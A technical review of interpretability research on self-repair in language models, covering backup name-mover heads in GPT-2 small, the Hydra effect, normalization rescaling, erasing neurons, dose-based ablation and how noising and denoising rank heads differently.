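The matched wrong heads were the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three, that were closest to the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets did not bring out the backups, so the ranking doesn't just reflect how much the intervention disrupts the model. When the normalization divisor was fixed at its intact value, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling by normalization therefore doesn't explain most of the backups' growth. Using mean replacement (AUC 0.974) or resampling (AUC 0.961) instead of zero ablation also made little difference.

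Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to draw up a second list of heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Ranking heads by growth identified the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ranking by ablation effect in the intact model.

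That second list weakens the case that only damage can reveal a backup. The proof covers perfectly dormant heads and measurements of one head at a time, but the real backups can be detected in other ways. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96 on the documented backups. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93. Both rankings use only the intact model, though the first requires knowing what a name mover does.

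Gong and colleagues next tested whether the eight highest-ranked heads produce the recovery. After removing the name movers, they froze these heads at their outputs from the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups and an average of 0.27 when they froze random heads. The four undocumented heads among the eight may therefore also help compensate.

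They also added the eight heads to a circuit without backups. They measured incompleteness as the gap between how much the full model loses when the name movers are removed and how much the circuit loses. Adding the eight heads lowered this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the documented backups instead lowered it to 0.30, and adding random heads raised it to 0.50. But a lower gap doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads. Choosing heads by their effect after removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, gave the lowest gap, 0.18, although that set contained just one documented backup.

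### Looking for backups in other models

No other model has a documented list of backups to check against. In eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, along with ten more heads. Heads chosen by growth did more damage than random heads in every model, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. This is weak evidence of backups, because removing a head that already matters in the intact model also adds to the damage. Heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact models did slightly more damage on average, 6.9 times as much as random heads, compared with 6.7 times for heads chosen by growth.

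A more direct test compared each head's growth with how much of the recovery it accounted for, measured by freezing the head. Across twelve combinations of primary set and prompt type in GPT-2 small, the correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup circuit and found none. They studied whether a model predicts that a person or a thing will come next. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" by a thing. In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found circuits that restored at least 85% of the difference between such prompts. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced this to less than 10%, while no other set of 20 they tried reduced it below 58%.

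Punzo and colleagues then deleted each circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best new circuit restored 0.04% of the difference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit restored 5.6%. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

Their deletion may also have cut off the input to any backup. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the most important in these circuits, and a later backup would probably need the same information about the verb. In the name task, the primary and backup name movers both depend on signals from earlier heads, so deleting that whole circuit would have disabled the backups too. The backups appeared because Wang and colleagues removed only the last step. The animacy result is good evidence that these models have no separate route from input to output that can replace the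 circuit, but it is weaker evidence against backups for individual parts of the circuit.

### Does a backup belong in an explanation of the intact model?

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that removing one component at a time can miss backup heads, and illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. A researcher who removes one cause at a time will miss Billy's throw, just as they will miss a backup head. Mueller argues that missing even a few parts of a circuit could matter, because models may store some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others. The missing parts would then be concentrated in those kinds and would bias the overall picture.

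But the example can also support the opposite conclusion. Only Suzy's rock broke the bottle, so an explanation of how it broke can leave Billy out. He has to be included when the question is whether the bottle would have survived without Suzy. Wang and colleagues defend completeness with a different case, in which two identical circuits both run and either is enough to produce the answer. The model uses both of those circuits on every input, unlike an idle backup.

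Including backups also makes the explanation depend on what the researcher chose to remove. Removing a different primary set would make different heads act as backups, and a researcher could then remove those and look for backups of the backups. Mueller's proposed remedy goes further by including any component if ablating it harms the behavior or if injecting a high activation into it produces the behavior. Noising and denoising, which rank the heads in this circuit differently, are a paired version of the same idea. The injection test would also include hidden pathways, which ordinary inputs never use.

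The measurements support giving the backup heads a limited role in an account of GPT-2 small's ordinary behavior. In the intact model, they add 0.57 to the logit difference, a bit less than a quarter of what the name movers add. The 1.68 they add once the name movers are removed belongs in an account of the damaged model. The name movers' influence on the backups' attention is also part of the intact computation. Leaving it out would lead to the false prediction that the model fails without its name movers, which would mislead anyone trying to delete the behavior.

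The case for a larger role would be stronger if the backups also took over on ordinary text. In all of these experiments, an intervention silenced the name movers. If the name movers write little and the backups write more in some natural sentences, then taking over is part of the model's normal operation.

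## Self-repair in larger models: a reaction to damage or an opposition already present

The backup heads in GPT-2 small serve one narrow task. Wang and colleagues suggested that they might be a product of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any single one. McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in a language model with 7 billion parameters, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla and trained without dropout.

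### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that require the model to recall a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the direct effect of each of the model's 32 layers on the logit of its top answer. They also measured each layer's total effect on that logit, using resample ablation with values from 15 other prompts.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that use it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many of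 the later MLP layers lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

To measure compensation across all prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of every later layer and compared the sum with the direct effect of the layer they had removed. The linear fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

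Attention layers supplied much of the compensation early in the network, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the top answer. So the idea that a new head replaces a lost one fits poorly at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable.

McGrath and colleagues say their result disproves the dropout explanation. It shows that a model can compensate for ablation without dropout, though dropout could still strengthen the effect in models trained with it. They conjecture instead that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would reward the same robustness, but they did not test this.

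### Single heads on general text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one head at a time, replacing its output with a value from an unrelated passage. They measured the effect on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public training dataset. They tested several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of them.

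They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and the ablation removes all of it, so that ΔDE = −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads have a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed repair. The repair was partial on average and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect did not correlate with the change in the logit after ablation.

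They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

### Normalization rescales what is left

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after those heads, and the repair must have come from that normalization.

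Removing a head that points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, a head with nothing else downstream changes the logit by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The logit here is measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. If the correct token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because rescaling adds 0.2 to the original logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51. With a ratio of 1.06, rescaling adds 0.6 and removing the head subtracts 0.53, so the logit rises by 0.07. A small change in the divisor can cause this overcorrection because it rescales the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's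 contribution. Scoring by logit difference doesn't remove the problem, since the rescaling multiplies the difference too.

Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, again on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had supported it. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization while ablating.

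Rushing and Nanda's summary figure for this mechanism, about 30%, is the repair from normalization as a share of the head's direct effect, although their discussion calls it a share of self-repair. They capped the share on each token between 0 and 100% before averaging because the raw ratios were too extreme to use, and capping can inflate an average. For example, two tokens with shares of −100% and +100% average to zero, but after capping they average to 50%. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a measurement of its size.

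The same rescaling distorts gradient-based scores, which use the slope of the output with respect to a component to estimate the effect of removing it. This takes much less compute than ablating each component separately. In the example above, suppose the head's output along the direction of the stream is 2% of the stream's length. Strengthening the head raises the logit directly, but it also enlarges the divisor, which shrinks the whole logit of 10. The gradient score is therefore 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.3. Treating the divisor as a constant when computing the slope gives 0.5, the head's actual contribution.

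Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, built this freeze into a method for ranking components. To test the freeze, they ranked the words of a prompt with and without it, then measured how much the model's prediction worsened when the top-ranked words were removed. The freeze usually raised this score, but not in every model. On a set of yes/no questions, leaving it out lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.36 for LLaMA-3.2 1B and from 0.59 to 0.37 for Gemma-2 2B. For Qwen-2.5 3B, leaving it out raised the score on five of six datasets.

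Edin and colleagues also describe repair within a single attention head. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens that carry the same information. If a researcher suppresses the attention score of one, the weights must still add up to 1, so the other token receives the whole weight and the head's output doesn't change. The researcher has to suppress both scores to see that the head used that information. Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input they examined. This repair doesn't depend on detecting damage because, like normalization, it results from arithmetic that runs on every input.

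### Neurons that stop erasing

The other mechanism is the one McGrath and colleagues had seen in MLP layers. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component reads that signal and subtracts 0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but together they add only 0.3x. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one stops subtracting. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x, and the formula for self-repair gives 0.7x of repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

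They traced the self-repair to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer, selected the tokens where that layer repaired the most, and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. On most of these tokens, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they selected.

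The neurons varied from token to token. In the Pythia example, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Around 40% of the neurons in a layer also shifted slightly, mostly canceling one another out, so a few erasing neurons only partly explain self-repair.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one case of erasure from beginning to end in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. Head 2 of the first layer writes a vector b into the residual stream. To track it, they computed

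(a · b) / |b|²

where a is the stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if it is gone. It stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to b and together removed about 91% of it.

Janiak and colleagues showed that these heads respond to b itself by subtracting b from the values that the six heads read, while leaving it in the stream. Most of the erasure stopped, and 91% of b remained after the third layer's attention. The heads therefore cancel b because they read it, and they do so when the model runs normally, with no damage to respond to.

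Erasure also makes the direct effect misleading. The first-layer head's output happens to align with certain words, including "bottom". On a prompt about something in a cupboard, on either the top or the bottom, the head seemed to promote "bottom" over "top". The apparent effect was just as large when Janiak and colleagues ran the head on 300 unrelated passages instead, so it did not come from the prompt. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads canceled about 61% of the head's apparent contribution on average.

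A small total effect understates how much the intact network relies on the removed part if a dormant backup took over after the ablation. The small total effect is more accurate when the cause is erasure. In the example, the early component adds only 0.3x to the intact network's output after the later component responds to it, so the direct effect of x overstates its contribution. An experimenter who sees a logit barely move after an ablation needs to know which of these has happened.

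### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of the erasure kind. On their account, some later components always oppose an earlier one in proportion to its signal, so an ablation that weakens the signal reduces this opposition and doesn't switch anything on. Neither ordinary ablation nor conditional co-ablation, the method that found backups by their growing importance, can show this, because each compares only two states, intact and damaged. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

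The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. For each model, the researchers kept the 478 to 598 pairs in which it judged both statements correctly. They then identified a core in each model, one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

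Let a(x) be the core's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = [a(x) + a(x′)]/2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the core to a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 at the core's normal value and −1 at the partner's value. It is 0 at the midpoint, where the core no longer separates true from false.

Next they measured how much a later direction contributes at each dose. A direction here is a single neuron, or a comparable small part of an attention head or MLP layer. The researchers replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how much of the preference for the right answer disappeared. A positive contribution E means that the direction supports the right answer, and a negative one that it works against it. They computed the replacement with the partner's core moved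 by the same dose in mirror image. Their proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. The intercept, own, is what the direction contributes from other sources when the core contributes nothing to the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

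Suppose the core is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4, and that a counterweight has own = −0.1 and γ = −0.4. The last column of the table shows a different, invented component that responds only once the core's signal is completely gone.

| Dose | Core on the true statement | Core on the false partner | Counterweight | Component with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
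| +1 (normal) | 6 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +½ | 5 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| −½ | 3 | 5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| −1 (full swap) | 2 | 6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

A researcher who tested only the normal state and the full swap would see both components go from opposing the right answer by 0.5 to supporting it by 0.3, even though the counterweight's relation to the core never changed.

The formula also shows that a standard ablation gives little control over the dose. In this example, zeroing the core on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, which is beyond a full swap. On the false statement, the contrast has the opposite sign, so zeroing gives a dose of +2 and exaggerates the normal signal. In a pair where the core takes the values 4.5 and 3.5, zeroing gives a dose of −8 on the true statement. Mean ablation has the same problem whenever a pair's contrast is small, and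 it reached doses as large as 5.1 in the four models.

### The evidence for a steady slope

Ahmad and colleagues used only the model's weights to choose which directions to test, looking for ones that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, although that ratio depends on how they picked the candidates.

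The clearest counterweight in Gemma-2-9B is a neuron in layer 38 that promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model, it lowered the preference for the right answer by 1.42 on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. After a full swap of the core, it raised that preference by 0.47 and 0.61 respectively, making up for 17% and 25% of what the swap removed. Counterweights compensated less in other models. In Llama-3-8B, the leading one supplied less than 2% of the preference that remained on true statements.

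To test the line, the researchers fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and only then ran the doses of +½ and −½. The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each direction's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This accuracy required separate intercepts for true and false statements. With one intercept for both, the line predicted Mistral-7B worse than a flat average did.

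These tests support a smooth response more than an exactly straight one. The new doses lay between the old ones, and a curve through the same three points predicted the responses with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues report this and describe the straight line as a leading approximation. Beyond a full swap, most responses level off and the straight line no longer fits.

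If the opposition is built into the network, its strength should be visible in the weights. A later neuron responds most to directions that match its input weights, so the researchers compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors that each later direction reads. Directions with a better match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match only ranks the directions and doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates with a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as with the slope, so it is not separate evidence for the slope.

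The pattern doesn't come from instruction tuning. Counterweights in the tuned models behaved the same way before tuning, though often more weakly.

### The name movers on the same axis

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core, and created pairs by swapping the two names. Ten heads in their version of the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

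Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. A proportional release is what one would expect from a head that suppresses copied names. The response of head 11.10, another negative name mover, was curved and did not fit the law. When the researchers included head 10.7 in the core and moved it along with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight, which suggests that head 11.10 had been responding to the name movers largely through head 10.7.

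The evidence on the backup heads is weaker. Six of the eight on Wang and colleagues' list come after the core. Four of them followed the law, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and the slopes of the other two were indistinguishable from zero. (Ahmad and colleagues label a seventh head, 11.6, as a backup, but it isn't on the original list.) The results also depend somewhat on the intact run. Without that point in the fit, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable slope, while a head that comes before the core, and so can't respond to it, appeared to gain one.

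In the intact model, the backups together already add to the right name's score, so "opposition already present" does not quite describe them either. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers make the backups attend less to the name, which reduces their contribution without making it count against the answer. The weights of the ten late heads are consistent with this. The steepness of a head's slope correlated with how well the name movers' output matches the weights that decide where the head attends, but not with how well it matches the weights that decide what the head copies.

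### How far the argument reaches

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on 81 directions they selected for their connection to truth words. The McGrath and Rushing studies covered factual recall and general text, where compensation was much less orderly. Nobody has yet fitted dose curves for those settings.

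A more basic difficulty is that the law describes swaps, but researchers observe self-repair after deletions. In a dosed swap, the core still separates the two statements unless the dose is zero. A zero or mean ablation gives the core the same value on both, so it can't separate them. If a researcher then measures a later direction by swapping in its partner value from the same ablated model, the core's influence cancels out and only the direction's own contribution is left, which is −0.1 in the worked example whichever constant the researcher inserts. An appendix to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* derives this. The main text instead puts λ(v) into the law, which for zero ablation gives +0.7 on the true statement and −0.9 on the false one. These average to −0.1, so the two methods give the same average for the pair but different values for each statement.

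On this account, an ordinary ablation can remove a counterweight's opposition to the right answer but can't turn it into support. The cases in which a direction switches from opposition to support come from swaps. Compensation should therefore be smaller after a deletion than after a swap, unless the direction also gathers some information of its own.

The difference between swaps and deletions also limits what the study can show about normalization. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change in three leading counterweights, or 0.6% if the dose stays within the natural range. Rescaling also can't explain a change from opposition to support, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. But these results come from swaps, which insert a new signal of similar or greater size, so the residual stream need not get shorter. In several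 of their conditions it got longer. A deletion usually shortens it, and Rushing and Nanda found the normalization effect with deletions. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletions, and they recommend freezing the normalization in that case. Their percentage is therefore compatible with Rushing and Nanda's. The two also measure different things, since Ahmad and colleagues report a share of the change in a single direction, while Rushing and Nanda report a capped share of a head's direct effect.

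In the models with two core neurons, moving both at once at low doses changed the later directions by more than the sum of the changes from moving each one separately. If the two neurons had independent linear effects, the combined change would equal that sum. Ahmad and colleagues explain the excess by noting that when only one core neuron is moved, the other still carries part of the signal. That may be right, but a backup that activates only after both neurons have failed would also produce an excess.

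### Telling a switch from a slope

A linear response doesn't by itself rule out a dormant backup. The toy backup from the start, which writes 0.8 · max(0, 2 − a), outputs 0 when the primary's value a is at its normal level of 2, and its output rises linearly as a falls below 2. A line fitted over that range would make the backup look like a counterweight, with a positive intercept that exactly cancels the negative slope term at a = 2.

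Ahmad and colleagues compared 14 directions in Llama-3-8B that started to support the right answer after an intervention. Eight of them had no reliable effect on the verdict in the intact model. One has an intercept of +0.002 and a slope of −0.002, so its effect at the normal dose is zero. This direction may have a steady slope that other inputs happen to balance, or it may stay inactive until the core weakens.

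Raising the core slightly above its normal value would distinguish the two explanations. A steady counterweight should oppose the core more strongly, while the toy backup would stay at zero because its threshold is at the normal value. The doses in the study run from +1 downward, so the study doesn't test values above normal.

The average over prompts can also hide a switch. Imagine a component that jumps abruptly from −0.5 to +0.3, but at a different dose for each statement, with the jumps spread evenly between +1 and −1. At dose λ, a fraction (1 − λ)/2 of the statements have jumped, so the average is

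−0.5 + 0.8 · (1 − λ)/2 = −0.1 − 0.4λ

This matches the counterweight's line in the table exactly, although no single statement responds gradually. The held-out test compared the law with averages over hundreds of statements. Curves for individual statements, with more doses between +1 and −1, would show whether the steadiness is real.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would be a true switch if it had almost no connection to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They also accept that their results don't rule out such a switch elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda offer a reason to expect something closer to a switch. They suggest that many heads respond to a signal that a task still needs doing, and that the earliest capable head does the task and marks it as done. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds. In support, they report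 that the backup name movers began to copy names when given the same input that the name movers receive. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less as more of its own output is added to its input, so even a "task done" signal may have a graded effect. However, they had the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads are not repaired at all.

The most useful evidence would come from runs with no intervention. A core neuron's activation varies from sentence to sentence, and if the slope is steady, the counterweight should oppose the core more strongly wherever the core is more active. Rushing and Nanda observed GPT-2 small's backup heads copying names in general text, so these heads don't act only after ablation. They don't report whether this happens mainly when the name movers are writing less than usual.

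## Patching the same heads in opposite directions gives different rankings

Most self-repair experiments damage a working model, as noising does. Denoising instead restores one head's clean output in a corrupted run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared how the two methods rank heads across several models and tasks. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 medium, the two rankings were barely related, although they would be similar if both methods measured a head's importance.

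### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements with logic gates. Suppose component C produces the answer and reads from A and B. If C needs clean input from both, A and B form an AND circuit, and noising either one alone has an effect, but denoising either one alone does not. If either input is enough, they form an OR circuit, and only denoising has an effect when one is patched alone. On this view, a later head and the earlier head it depends on behave like an AND circuit, and redundant heads, such as backups, behave like an OR circuit.

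*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an ADDER gate, in which C sums its inputs, and uses the gates to classify connections. If only noising finds a connection, it belongs to an AND gate. If only denoising finds it, it belongs to an OR gate, and if both do, it belongs to an ADDER. The two searches must be equally strict, because a stricter one would miss some ADDER connections, which would then be mislabelled as AND or OR.

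### Four runs of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the gates with a quantity that can take any value. Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Y(x, x′) is the score when the model runs on x but one head's output comes from x′, and the other three combinations work the same way. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′)

Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect:

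NIE = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)

The difference between them is the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′)

For input A of each gate, the four runs give these values:

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x, x), everything clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y(x, x′), only A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(x′, x), only A clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(x′, x′), everything corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
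| PIE (denoising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NIE (noising) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| INT | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The interaction arises because later layers receive a head's output only as part of a sum with the rest of the residual stream, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that travels around the head its bypass. The bypass carries information from the corrupted prompt in denoising and from the clean prompt in noising, so later layers may respond differently to the same change in the head.

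They describe the noising effect as the component's own effect plus an interaction that inflates or deflates it. But the algebra is no reason to prefer denoising. Both methods change only the head's output, against different backgrounds, and one could equally treat NIE as basic and PIE as NIE minus an interaction. The names also depend on convention, since Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that term for what they call the pure indirect effect. For a claim about the intact network on clean prompts, the clean background seems more relevant, although Y(x, x′) and Y(x′, x) are both hybrid states.

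### When the interaction vanishes

Let Ψ(z) be the final score as a function of the residual stream z at the point where the head writes. Changing the prompt from x′ to x moves the head's output by a vector δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram with these two vectors as sides, and

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. Second derivatives measure curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. It follows that

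|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature in the parallelogram)

Take a stream with one coordinate and Ψ(z) = z². Suppose the corrupted run has z = 0, the head adds 1 and the bypass adds 3. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 1, so PIE = 1. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the score from 16 to 9, so NIE = 7. The interaction is 6, which equals 1 × 2 × 3, since the second derivative of z² is 2. If Ψ(z) = 5z instead, patching the head changes the score by 5 in either run, so the interaction is zero. The interaction is zero for a patch of any size when the later layers are affine (a linear function plus a constant), because their slope is the same wherever the bypass moves the stream.

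The interaction is also zero if the later layers respond to the head and the bypass separately and add the results, even if each response is nonlinear. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

### How far the rankings disagree

They then ranked all the heads in each model twice, once by each effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

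| Task | Corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
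| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small differ only in the corruption, so they support the explanation that more distant prompts produce more interaction. Distance can't explain everything, since the same corruptions gave lower correlations in larger models. These correlations also weight every head equally, including many whose effects are close to zero and whose order hardly matters.

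More similar prompts bring the rankings into agreement but can hide part of the circuit. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, and noising leaves all four induction heads, which help detect the repeat, out of the top 26. When the corrupted sentence uses three unrelated names, noising ranks one of these heads, 5.5, second of all 144 heads.

### Head 9.9 and its neighbors

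The rankings also differ for the most important heads. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small. In each pair, the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
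| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels nearly nine-tenths of the effect. Corrupting head 9.6, a name mover, raises the logit difference, so it ranks among the three most harmful heads in the model under noising.

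The later heads that oppose the name movers probably contribute to these negative interactions. In a clean run, these negative name movers suppress Mary less when a name mover stops copying it. The corrupted sentence usually doesn't contain Mary, so when the researcher restores head 9.9, they have no earlier mention of the name to attend to and would offset less of the head's effect on the logits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

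Heads 5.5 and 8.6 show the opposite pattern. They help keep the name movers from selecting John, which is useful only if the sentence contains both names. Restoring their signal in a sentence about three other people barely helps the model predict Mary. A ranking by PIE therefore leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads out of the top 26, while a ranking by noising includes all nine.

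The PIE also varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its average.

### Where the gates fall short

A positive interaction is consistent with an AND circuit and a negative one with an OR circuit, but either can have other causes. To find which heads interact, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction, which is how much the effect of noising head B changes when head A is already corrupted. The cross-interaction is negative in an AND circuit, because B has nothing to contribute once A is corrupted, and positive in an OR circuit, because B becomes essential.

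All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head gave negative values, as expected for heads that work in series. All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover gave positive values, even though the negative name movers also have positive interactions and so should have given negative values too.

The S-inhibition heads help the model favor Mary, and the negative name movers reduce that preference. Corrupting head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, halves the reduction, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. The positive value here comes from this interaction rather than from redundancy, the usual cause. AND and OR gates can't describe it because they can't represent a component that works against the answer.

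### Why removing the circuit hurts more than removing every head

The same arithmetic applies to groups of heads. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. Corrupting only the circuit heads lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

With the circuit intact, corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44, so they help. If the two groups acted independently, corrupting every head would lower the score by 4.75 (circuit) + 1.44 (other heads) = 6.19. It actually lowers the score by 3.67, and the difference of 2.52 is the cross-interaction between the groups. Once the circuit is corrupted, corrupting the other heads raises the score by 1.08, so in that state they were pushing the model toward John. The clean score on sentences of this kind is about 3.56, so corrupting every head leaves the model roughly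 neutral between the names, while corrupting only the circuit leaves it favoring John by about 1.2.

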